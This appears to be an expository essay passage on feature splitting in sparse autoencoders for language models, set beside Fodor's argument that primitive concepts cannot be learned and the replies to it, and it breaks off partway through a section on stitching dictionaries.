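# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and whether a neural network has a fixed set of primitive representations

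## What does a sparse autoencoder find inside a network?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few units chosen from a long list, and many of the units have a meaning that a person can put into words, such as "text in Arabic script". Researchers adopted the method hoping to list the basic units a network uses to represent things. But they have to choose the list's length before training, and each length gives a different list. A longer list often has several narrow units where a shorter one has a single broad unit, an effect called feature splitting. Which units are basic also matters for a famous argument about learning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a primitive concept, meaning one that has no other concepts as parts, and his argument seems to presuppose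 that something determines which concepts are primitive. Feature splitting and Fodor's argument therefore both raise the question of whether a system that learns has a fixed set of primitive representations.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. In simple cases, each number is the output of one neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied a very small language model whose activations had 512 numbers each.

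Certain neurons in image-recognition networks respond to curves and to little else. Neurons this specific seem to be rare in language models. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page). An older image network has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are usually called "polysemantic".

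Researchers therefore looked at directions instead of single neurons. A direction in activation space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model uses to encode individual words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out the general claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation decomposes into features that can be understood separately, and each feature corresponds to a direction. If the features have values a₁, a₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, then the activation is the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … . The features may be very complicated functions of the text, but the activation has to be a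 linear function of their values.

A feature is harder to define, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as well as "cat" and "car", and it looks like a mixture of two features. It could be any property that people understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may represent a chemical structure for which nobody yet has a concept. They worked with the third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular and did not commit to it. When they rejected the first definition, they assumed that "cat" and "car" are units and that their sum is a compound. This is an intuition about which representations are primitive, and researchers adopted it before anyone had a method for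 checking it.

### More features than dimensions

Neurons may be polysemantic simply because the directions of the features do not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap and a rotation would separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this case to show that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove anything beyond this kind of misalignment.

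Superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Because almost perpendicular directions overlap slightly, when one feature is present, the readings along neighbouring directions also change a little. This interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

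Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in a plane, whose directions are 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, with value t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one. But if all three features are present with equal values, their vectors cancel to zero, and no procedure can distinguish this input from an empty one. The scheme works because the features are rare and so seldom occur together.

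Small networks, at least, learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. The researchers knew which features to look for because they had built them into the training data. Nobody has a list of the features in a large language model, and the researchers wrote that it was very unclear how far their results would carry over.

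### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, we can try to recover those directions from a large collection of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced the method for language models, assumes that every activation is a sparse combination of unknown vectors, the "ground truth network features", and tries to recover them.

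The autoencoder has two halves. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give for the dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, with the letters slightly simplified, they are:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn it into M numbers, one for each unit, or latent, on the list, and the function σ sets most of these to zero. The result, f(x), gives the value of every latent for this token. A latent is active, or "fires", when its value is above zero. Each of the M columns of the decoder matrix D is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, then adds the products and a second offset c to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x. The list of directions is the dictionary, and M is its size or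 width.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S measures how much the latents are in use and the number λ sets the penalty's weight. S can be the L0 of f(x), which is the count of active latents, or the L1, which is the sum of their values. Bricken and colleagues used L1, and Lieberum and colleagues used L0. A third design, TopK, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the K largest values for each token.

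For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), two latents are active, with values 3 and 4, since 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). The reconstruction error is 0, the L0 is 2 and the L1 is 7. Switching off the first latent would lower the L0 to 1, but the reconstruction would become (0, 4) and the error would rise to 9. Under an L0 penalty, keeping both latents therefore gives a lower loss as long as λ is below 9. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 7 = 7, while the values 2.5 and 3.5 have a loss of only 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. The L1 penalty thus makes the values slightly too small even when the right latents are active, which is one reason later designs moved away from it.

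The example has as many latents as dimensions, but real dictionaries are usually far wider than the activations they describe. For the same 512-neuron layer, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The loss doesn't determine the size of the dictionary, so the researcher has to choose it.

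The equations also have the two hypotheses built into them. As *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) points out, the decoder's weighted sum expresses the linear representation hypothesis, and the choice of M greater than n expresses superposition. The autoencoder will return a dictionary whether or not these hypotheses are true of the network, so the dictionary's existence is not evidence for them.

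### How a latent gets its label

Training produces directions and values but no description of what each latent responds to. To find one, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages on which the latent is most active, and looks for what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues identified a latent for Arabic script in this way and then measured how well the description fitted. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active.

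Dictionaries now have far too many latents for people to read through, so language models do most of the labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They record the latents' values over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they show a language model 40 short activating excerpts, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it for a description. A second model, given only the description, must identify which excerpts in a new set activate the latent, and its success rate is the label's score. Labelling a million latents cost about $200. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still follows the same pattern. Its labels have at most 20 words, and the model is tested on predicting how strongly each of 50 documents activates the latent.

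The label depends on which excerpts the first model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples are often specific but miss much of what the latent responds to, while labels based on an even sample across all levels of activity can be too broad to mean anything. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects to using verbal labels to test interpretability at all. It counts a latent as interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if no one can put the rule into words.

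The text that activates a latent shows only a correlation, so researchers also intervene by changing the latent's value. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero while the model was processing Arabic, and its predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse. When they held latents at a high value, the model generated text that matched the latents' labels. Sometimes researchers can find a simple label only by intervening. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that activates on text with no obvious pattern but, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation.

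### Latents and features

Early papers used the word "feature" both for a unit of the autoencoder and for whatever the network itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately called the first a latent. The distinction matters because we can observe latents directly in a trained autoencoder, while the claim that the network represents a particular feature is a hypothesis. Their release contains more than 30 million latents across some 400 autoencoders, but they warned that many probably overlap, so this count is not an estimate of how many features the Gemma models have.

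A latent may match a feature of the network only partly, even when its label looks right. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent that is active on most tokens beginning with "S" and would naturally be labelled "starts with S". But it does not activate on the token "short". A latent specific to that word carries the first-letter information instead, and the model's behaviour still depends on that information. Beginning with "S" is a good candidate for a feature of the network, but the latent with that label covers only part of it.

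High scores for labels do not show that a feature is a unit of the network either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders while holding either the directions or the firing patterns at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A direction that training has barely moved from a random start can evidently get a respectable label, and it would be odd to call it a unit of the network for that reason. Shi and colleagues separate several claims about a feature, including that its value can be read from the activation, that a method has recovered its actual direction, and that the network's behaviour depends on it. Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others.

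### Why a larger dictionary looked like the answer

Researchers still had reasonable grounds to hope that a dictionary could list the network's own features. One mathematical reason came from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long vector from a shorter one. In general this is impossible because too many long vectors would fit, but it is often possible if the long vector has few enough nonzero entries. Superposed features seemed to be such a case.

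Bricken and colleagues also offered empirical evidence. An annotator scored neurons and latents on how well a description fitted them, without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. When the researchers scrambled the language model's weights and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model, most of the interpretable structure disappeared, so it did not come from the text alone. They also trained a second language model from a different random start. The typical latent had a counterpart there with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. That would be unlikely if the latents were accidents of a single training run.

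From this they conjectured that there is an idealized set of features, which the method would return with an unlimited dictionary size. A small dictionary would summarize that set, with one broad latent in place of several similar features, and a larger one would add detail. If so, the choice of size hardly matters in principle, since every dictionary approximates the same set. They stayed agnostic about whether models are really composed of features. Leask and colleagues later called a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller ones).

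Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents, and the conjecture depends on the hope that no other dictionary could do this as well as the true one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, which they made by combining 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as is usual in language, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the true directions and the others between 7 and 9 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore find the true dictionary in favourable conditions, but good reconstruction is weak evidence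 that it has, even when it is given the right number of latents, which nobody knows for a real language model.

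## Why did Fodor think primitive concepts cannot be learned?

Fodor's argument is about human minds, and its basic units are concepts. In his sense, a concept is a part of a thought. Someone who has the concept CHOCOLATE can think about chocolate and want some. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, so DOG is the concept and "dog" the word.) Fodor's view, called the language of thought hypothesis, was that concepts are symbols in the head that combine into thoughts as words combine into sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, its defenders hold that we can accurately describe the brain, at a high level of abstraction, as encoding the sentences of a formal language rather than a spoken one like English. William of Ockham wrote the first systematic treatment around 1323. The idea was later neglected for centuries,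 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* treats Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975) as the turning point in its revival.

One reason to believe in such a language is that thoughts seem to have reusable parts. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann, and there is no longest thought. Similar facts about sentences suggest that a sentence gets its meaning from its parts and their arrangement, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes how one can infer the same about thought. BROWN COW is then a complex concept, with BROWN and COW as parts, and a concept without parts is primitive. Fodor wrote in *Concepts* (1998) that the theory requires infinitely many complex concepts and finitely many primitive ones. But the theory doesn't settle whether COW is primitive.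 Fodor and his critics mostly argue about lexical concepts, which are concepts like COW that a single word expresses.

### The argument and the flurg experiment

Fodor restated the argument many times over more than thirty years. Its core is this:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts that she already has.
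3. A primitive concept has no parts, so she cannot state what it applies to in other terms. The right hypothesis has to use the concept itself.
4. Therefore she would need to have a primitive concept already in order to learn it, which means that she cannot learn it.

Fodor defended the first premise mainly by ruling out alternatives. A blow on the head, a pill or an operation might leave someone with a new concept, but this would not be learning, because none of these gives evidence about what the concept applies to. If learning a concept means getting it from experiences that count as evidence, Fodor could see no way to learn one except by guessing what it applies to and checking the guess.

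Fodor illustrated his argument with a type of experiment that psychologists used to study concept learning, which Laurence and Margolis (2002) describe in *Radical Concept Nativism*. The experimenter invents a word, such as "flurg", and shows the subject a series of cards with coloured shapes on them. The subject says whether each card is flurg, and the experimenter tells her whether she is right. If "flurg" means green, a subject who starts with the hypothesis CIRCLE will go wrong on a red circle, and she will eventually try GREEN, which fits every card. But she could try GREEN, or notice that the flurg cards were green, only because she could already think of things as green, so she has learned what a word means without gaining a concept.

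Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No More Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, discusses a harder case, where a flurg is anything green or triangular. Suppose a learner is told that a green circle and a red triangle are flurgs but a yellow square is not. GREEN doesn't fit the triangle and TRIANGULAR doesn't fit the circle, but GREEN OR TRIANGULAR fits all three examples. The learner seems to gain a new concept, since she may never have combined these two before. As late as 1998, Fodor allowed that people could learn complex concepts in this way. But she must already have had GREEN and TRIANGULAR. If RED is primitive, then to learn it she would have to hypothesize that things fall under RED because they are red, and she cannot form that hypothesis without already having RED.

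### 1975: learning adds no expressive power

In *The Language of Thought*, Fodor drew a conclusion about expressive power, the range of things that a system of concepts can represent. The psychologist Susan Carey explains in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) that expressive power depends on the system's basic terms and its means of combining them.

With only GREEN and TRIANGULAR, a learner can sort the flurg cards into four types: green triangles, other green cards, other triangles, and the rest. Any concept she builds from the two with AND, OR and NOT applies to some selection of these types, and there are 2⁴ = 16 possible selections. Testing hypotheses can lead her to any of the sixteen but not to STRIPED, because none of her hypotheses separates striped cards from plain ones. If she also had STRIPED, she could distinguish eight types of card, with 2⁸ = 256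 possible selections. In a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980, Fodor maintained that we have no idea how any learning process could take someone from a poorer conceptual system to a richer one.

This version assumes that a learner's initial concepts, together with the ways she can combine them, determine what she can represent. It allows that different sets of primitives could produce the same range. Suppose MATCHING applies to a card that is both green and triangular, or neither. A learner whose primitives are GREEN and MATCHING can define TRIANGULAR: a card is triangular if it is both green and matching, or neither green nor matching. She can therefore express the same sixteen concepts as a learner whose primitives are GREEN and TRIANGULAR. Testing hypotheses will not take either learner beyond those sixteen, so the conclusion about expressive power does not depend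 on which concepts are primitive.

### 1981: most word-sized concepts are primitive

People could still learn many concepts if most ordinary concepts were complex. A child who started with MAN and UNMARRIED could learn BACHELOR by confirming that bachelors are unmarried men. Cain, in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, notes that Fodor entertained this possibility in 1975 but thought it hopeless by the time of his 1981 essay on innateness, because very few English words have definitions. (In 2005, however, Fodor attributed the premise that most concepts are primitive to the 1975 book.) If most lexical concepts are primitive and nobody can learn a primitive, most lexical concepts are unlearned. In 1981 Fodor took unlearned concepts to be innate, and so arrived at radical concept nativism, the thesis that nearly all lexical concepts are innate. Laurence and Margolis calculate that adults, who know at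 least 60,000 words, would then have at least 60,000 innate concepts, including CARBURETOR and BROCCOLI. Going by the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the number would be about half a million.

Fodor's main evidence was that attempts to define concepts had failed. Philosophers had long tried to define JUSTICE and KNOWLEDGE without success, and Wittgenstein had argued that even GAME has no definition. Fodor added the verb "paint". We might define painting something as covering it with paint, but an exploding paint factory covers the spectators with paint and does not paint them. Requiring an agent is not enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her shoes with paint has not painted them. Requiring the agent to act intentionally is not enough either, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, yet he was painting a picture on the ceiling,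 not painting the ceiling. If we require that covering the surface be the agent's primary intention, then Michelangelo counts as painting his brush when he dips it, since his primary intention is to cover its tip with paint. These definitions of the verb all fail even though they use the noun "paint".

A concept might have parts without having a definition. Many psychologists think that concepts are prototypes, which list the features that members of a category tend to have. Fodor replied that prototypes, unlike concepts, do not combine. There may be a prototypical grandmother, but there is no prototype for GRANDMOTHERS MOST OF WHOSE GRANDCHILDREN ARE MARRIED TO DENTISTS. The prototypical pet is a dog or a cat and the prototypical fish is something like a trout, but we could not work out from these that the prototypical pet fish is something like a goldfish. Others propose that a concept's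 identity depends on the theory in which it occurs. Fodor objected in *Concepts* that they never specify how much of the theory a person must know to have the concept.

This evidence does not fully support Fodor's conclusion. A run of failed definitions does not prove that no definition exists, and Laurence and Margolis point out that some of the counterexamples may depend on what sounds odd to say rather than on what "paint" means. Fodor also had no principled reason for thinking that definitions are the only relevant kind of structure. He stressed instead that there were no serious alternatives.

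The 1981 version of the argument assumes much more about the list of primitive concepts than the 1975 version does. It requires a fact about whether each lexical concept has parts in the thinker's mind. The learner whose primitives are GREEN and TRIANGULAR did not learn TRIANGULAR, so by Fodor's reasoning it is innate. For the learner whose primitives are GREEN and MATCHING, TRIANGULAR is complex, and she could have learned it. If there were no fact about which of these descriptions was true of a person, there would be no fact about whether her concept TRIANGULAR is innate.

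Many of Fodor's opponents also assumed that there is a set of primitive concepts. The linguist Ray Jackendoff accepted the logic of Fodor's argument "unconditionally", as Laurence and Margolis report, and disputed only whether lexical concepts have parts. At a 2005 symposium, which Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, the psychologist Jean Mandler suggested that infants start with about sixteen spatial primitives, such as CONTAINER, CONTACT and START OF PATH. An infant's first concept of an animal would then be of a thing that starts moving without contact, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Mandler and Fodor disagreed about how many primitives there are and what they are.

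### 2008: no concept is learned, and perhaps none is innate

Fodor later decided that he had conceded too much, and in *LOT 2* (2008) he argued that people cannot learn even complex concepts. To test the hypothesis that flurg cards are green or triangular, the subject has to think of cards as green or triangular. For Fodor, being able to think this is having the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, so she has the concept before she finishes the test. He had made the same argument about BACHELOR at the 2005 symposium. Learning BACHELOR would mean confirming that it applies to unmarried men, but anyone who can think about the property of being an unmarried man already has the concept, since BACHELOR and UNMARRIED MAN are by assumption the same concept.

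Fodor said he preferred this argument because it doesn't depend on the claim that most concepts are primitive, which was the premise people had disputed most. He thought psychologists had missed the argument because they equated having a concept with being able to sort things by whether they fall under it. In his view, we sort things by thinking about them, so thinking has to come before sorting.

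The 2008 version therefore does not depend on a list of primitives, but it does assume that there is a fact about whether a learner already has a given concept and a standard for when two concepts are the same. Without that standard, having UNMARRIED MAN would not amount to having BACHELOR.

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply with the example of a dancer who misses a class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches the others, forms a complex concept of the sequence of moves, and corrects her mistakes until she knows that only one step is missing. She watches once more and sees that the dancers cast up before the final turn. She then puts the whole sequence together for the first time, and she doesn't need to test it because she had all the evidence before the concept was complete. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could possibly learn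 a complex concept, since one counterexample is enough. But the dancer gathers her evidence move by move, which she couldn't do for a primitive concept because it has no parts.

Fodor also changed his mind about what follows if concepts are unlearned. "The distinction innate-learned isn't exhaustive," he told the symposium. A concept might be produced by what he called a brute-causal process, which involves no hypotheses or evidence, as when imprinting leads a young bird to follow its mother. His main example is triggering, in which an experience causes a concept to appear without being evidence for anything about it. Japola-DesVergnes takes the 2008 argument to imply that all concepts are innate, while Margolis and Laurence think it allows that no concepts are innate. Fodor's remark in 2005 favours the second reading. But he had not always separated triggering from innateness. In 1998, as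 Japola-DesVergnes points out, he wrote that one can trigger only a concept that is already "there, genetically specified", and also that acquiring RED requires only innate senses, which are not concepts. She objects that an innate mechanism for forming concepts does not imply a store of innate concepts.

If people acquire concepts through a brute-causal process, it is puzzling that they get DOORKNOB from encountering doorknobs and not from encountering giraffes. Hypothesis testing would explain this, because doorknobs are the best evidence about doorknobs, but anything could be a mere trigger. Fodor answered that being a doorknob partly consists in being the sort of thing that gives minds like ours the concept DOORKNOB. *Not Rational, But Not Brutely Causal Either* (2020) instead proposes a third category, "intelligible-causal processes", which are neither rational nor merely brute.

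In Berfrois' interview *LOT is a throwing together of ideas*, from some time after 2008, Fodor described a way to avoid the paradox while still treating learning as hypothesis testing. If concepts have no meaning beyond what they refer to, someone who already has another concept that applies to exactly the same people can learn BACHELOR. Fodor called this requirement very weak. That may be true for BACHELOR, but a learner whose only concepts were the sixteen built from GREEN and TRIANGULAR would have none that distinguished striped cards from plain ones.

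### Linking a new symbol to a property

Some critics have rejected the argument because of its conclusion. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have given us innate concepts of things that did not yet exist, such as carburettors. Laurence and Margolis agree that we should side with Darwin over Fodor if we have to choose, but they complain that this does not identify the argument's mistake. Cowie (1998), in *Mad Dog Nativism*, also rejected Fodor's nativism but denied that its faults were obvious. Other critics have pointed out that people learn a golf swing, or an aversion to a food that once made them ill, without testing hypotheses. Such cases count against the first premise, but Laurence and Margolis show that the 1981 argument does not need it. The argument can instead assume that every concept is either innate or constructed from primitives. Constructed concepts have structure,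 so lexical concepts must be innate if they have none.

Laurence and Margolis deny that construction is the only alternative to innateness. For the sake of argument, they adopt Fodor's own account of what gives a primitive symbol its meaning. On that account, a symbol means dog if dogs cause it to occur in thought, and if anything else that causes it, such as a cat on a dark night, does so only because dogs do. A person's beliefs about dogs are not part of the meaning. But something has to keep the symbol linked to dogs, and Laurence and Margolis call whatever does this a sustaining mechanism. Acquiring a primitive concept then means acquiring a symbol and a mechanism that links it to the right property.

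They sketch how a child might do this. She sees a dog, sets up a new mental symbol, and starts storing information with it about the animal's shape, movements and sounds. She also assumes that members of a kind share a hidden essential property, so she will stop applying the symbol to a toy dog once she finds out what is inside. Together, the stored information and this assumption lead her to apply the symbol to dogs and to correct herself when she applies it to something else. The symbol remains primitive because the stored information is not part of it. Another child could have the same concept but link it to dogs through different information.

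Experiments support parts of the sketch. Barbara Landau and her colleagues taught three-year-olds a made-up name for an object. The children accepted the name for 95 per cent of new objects with the same shape and 60 per cent of those with a different shape. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog without its blood and bones, or without its fur. The children more often judged that removing the insides changed what the thing was. These results show that children have the tendencies the sketch requires, but not that those tendencies produce a new primitive symbol. Laurence and Margolis also admit that every existing theory of how symbols get their meaning has serious difficulties.

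Fodor answered Laurence at the symposium by imagining people built so that studying hydrodynamics gave them the concept DOG. They would have acquired DOG without learning it, because what they studied is not evidence about dogs. Laurence replied that a child's information about how dogs look is relevant to dogs, and that responding sensibly to one's surroundings is learning. Fodor insisted that learning a concept requires an evidential relation between the experience and the concept, and predicted that any theory rich enough to provide that relation would already contain the concept. Laurence finally offered to give up the word "learning", but maintained that such concepts are neither innate nor acquired as irrationally as by a kick in the head.

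The two disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Fodor granted that a person has a concept if their symbol has the right link to the world, however that link arose. He could therefore agree that a mind may gain primitive concepts during its life, but he objected to calling the process rational. The claim in dispute is narrower than the 1981 claim that all primitive concepts are innate.

### Carey and Rey on whether new primitives arise

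Carey accepts Fodor's view that most lexical concepts are primitive, but argues that people still learn them. Her simplest example is the indigo bunting, a migratory bird that steers by the stars. Which stars mark north changes over a cycle of roughly 30,000 years, so natural selection is unlikely to have built in knowledge of which ones to follow. Instead, a nestling finds the point around which the night sky turns and stores the pattern of stars there. When researchers made a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that one. The bird considers no alternatives, so it is not testing hypotheses, and it does not define north in terms of anything it represented before.

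Carey thinks people have a similar mechanism for kinds of object. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms a new concept that applies to whatever is the same basic kind of thing as that animal. This description could be read as a definition built from concepts the learner already has, SAME KIND AS THAT, which would make KANGAROO complex. Carey replies that no definition fixes what counts as a kangaroo, because the learner is willing to revise everything she believes about the kind, including that it exists, since the animal she saw might have been a mutant raccoon.

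The philosopher Georges Rey had objected that Carey confuses manifest concepts with possessed ones. In Carey's account of his article, a concept is "manifest" if a person can use it now and "possessed" if she has the potential to use it. Rey held that expressive power concerns possessed concepts, so evidence of new manifest concepts does not show that expressive power has grown. Carey replies that on this definition everyone possesses at birth every concept they will ever use, which nobody would deny and which explains nothing. The bunting could learn any of a vast number of star patterns, but its brain does not contain a list of them. She argues that Rey can reach a substantive conclusion only by assuming that possessed concepts already exist in some form, or that new concepts are logical constructions from old ones, and she disputes this. Her reply answers the objection if it rests on the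 distinction alone, but it leaves open what a newborn can represent, which is a question for experiment.

Rey also asked why the learner forms KANGAROO and not KANGADILE, which applies to kangaroos until 2040 and to crocodiles afterwards. Every kangaroo seen so far fits both. Carey answers that the mechanism is built to produce concepts of basic kinds, and that psychologists have to find out how it is constrained. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) draws on computer science and information theory instead, and also concludes that people learn new concepts in an important sense.

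Carey's most ambitious example is number. She argues that infants can track a few individual objects and represent the approximate size of larger collections, but that neither ability gives them exact whole numbers. In her view, children acquire these through Quinean bootstrapping, a learning process that creates both a new symbol and a new role in thought for it to fill. Whether this increases expressive power depends on what the child is born with. Arithmetic follows from formal logic together with the principle that two collections have the same number if their members pair off one to one, so a child born with both could already express it in principle. Carey acknowledges that nobody yet knows what form innate logic takes. If it proved strong enough, she would withdraw the claim that bootstrapping adds expressive power in this case, but she would still hold that children do not derive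 the numbers from logic.

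## What happens to features as the dictionary grows?

Researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes on the same language model activations and compare the candidate units, or latents, that each one produces. A larger dictionary adds latents, but feature splitting also replaces some of the smaller dictionary's latents with narrower ones. Some of these narrower latents look like combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. The choice of dictionary size therefore affects which candidate units researchers find, as well as how many.

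### The first reports

Bricken and colleagues noticed the effect in latents for base64, a way of encoding binary data as letters, digits and a few other symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to activate on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered the same text, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

One of the three latents responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. Both had similar effects on the model's next-token predictions, except that the digit latent made further digits less likely. The researchers traced this difference to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so "8" followed by "9" becomes the single token "89", and the token after a digit is therefore not another digit. This distinction can help a model predict tokens, although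 it would mean little to a person reading the string.

The third latent followed no obvious rule, but the first clue was its strong response to a token that decodes to six spaces. Base64 can encode ordinary text as well as images, and the latent's strongest examples contained stretches that decode to ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation. None of the strongest examples for the other two latents did. So the third latent sorts base64 text by what the string encodes, while the other two sort it by the current token. These categories overlap, since a letter inside an encoded sentence fits the descriptions of two of the latents.

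Technical writing gave a similar result. The smallest dictionary had three latents for it, one of which responded to "the" in mathematical prose. Larger dictionaries had separate latents for "the" in machine-learning text, where the model predicts words like "dataset" and "classifier", and in abstract algebra, where it predicts "quotient" and "subgroup". The overall pattern was "more complex than a tree", because latents at one size both split and merged to form those at the next. In a tree, every narrow latent would come from a single broad one. A narrow latent that comes from two broad ones could be a feature that both had partly covered, or a combination of the two.

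Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained three much larger dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Near these, the two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, with no counterpart in the same region of the smallest. Some of the added latents therefore looked like splits of earlier ones, while others seemed to cover new subjects.

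Whether a subject gets its own latent depends on how often it appears in the training text. Chemical elements that the text mentions often almost always had one, while rare elements had none, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer elements. Cities, animals and foods followed the same pattern. As a rough rule, a concept had an even chance of its own latent once it made up about one in N of the training tokens, where N is the number of latents that ever fire. (In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the latents did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens.) By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Frequency has no obvious connection with being primitive. The concept of a rare element is presumably no more complex than that of a common one, but it would get its own latent only in a much larger dictionary.

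A missing latent also does not prove that information is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. This weakens their argument that Sonnet probably has many more features than they had found. They based it on the London boroughs, all of which Sonnet could name, though only about 60 per cent had a latent in the largest dictionary. Sonnet may have more features, but it may also represent some boroughs by combining features already in the dictionary.

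### Stitching one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries add information or only divide the same information differently. They ran separate tests for two of the three requirements for canonical units, completeness and atomicity. If a small dictionary is complete, adding latents from a larger one should not improve its reconstructions.

Each of their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries was twice the size of the previous one, starting from 768 latents. All eight were trained on the same text with the same sparsity penalty weight. The average number of active latents per token rose from 35 in the smallest dictionary to between 42 and 44 in the six largest, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

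An autoencoder's output is a sum, so a researcher can add a latent from another autoencoder by adding one more term, which is the basic operation of stitching. Suppose again that the activation is (3, 4). A small dictionary that contains only the direction (1, 0) reconstructs it as (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Adding a latent with direction (0, 1) and value 4 reduces the error to 0. Adding another latent with direction (1, 0) and value 3 instead gives (6, 0) and raises the error to 25, because the sum then contains the same information twice. Leask and colleagues called the first type novel latents and the second type reconstruction latents.

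Testing every combination of latents this way would take far too much computation, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. Adding the latent usually lowered the error if this similarity was below 0.7 and raised it if the similarity was above 0.7, so they classed latents below the threshold as novel.

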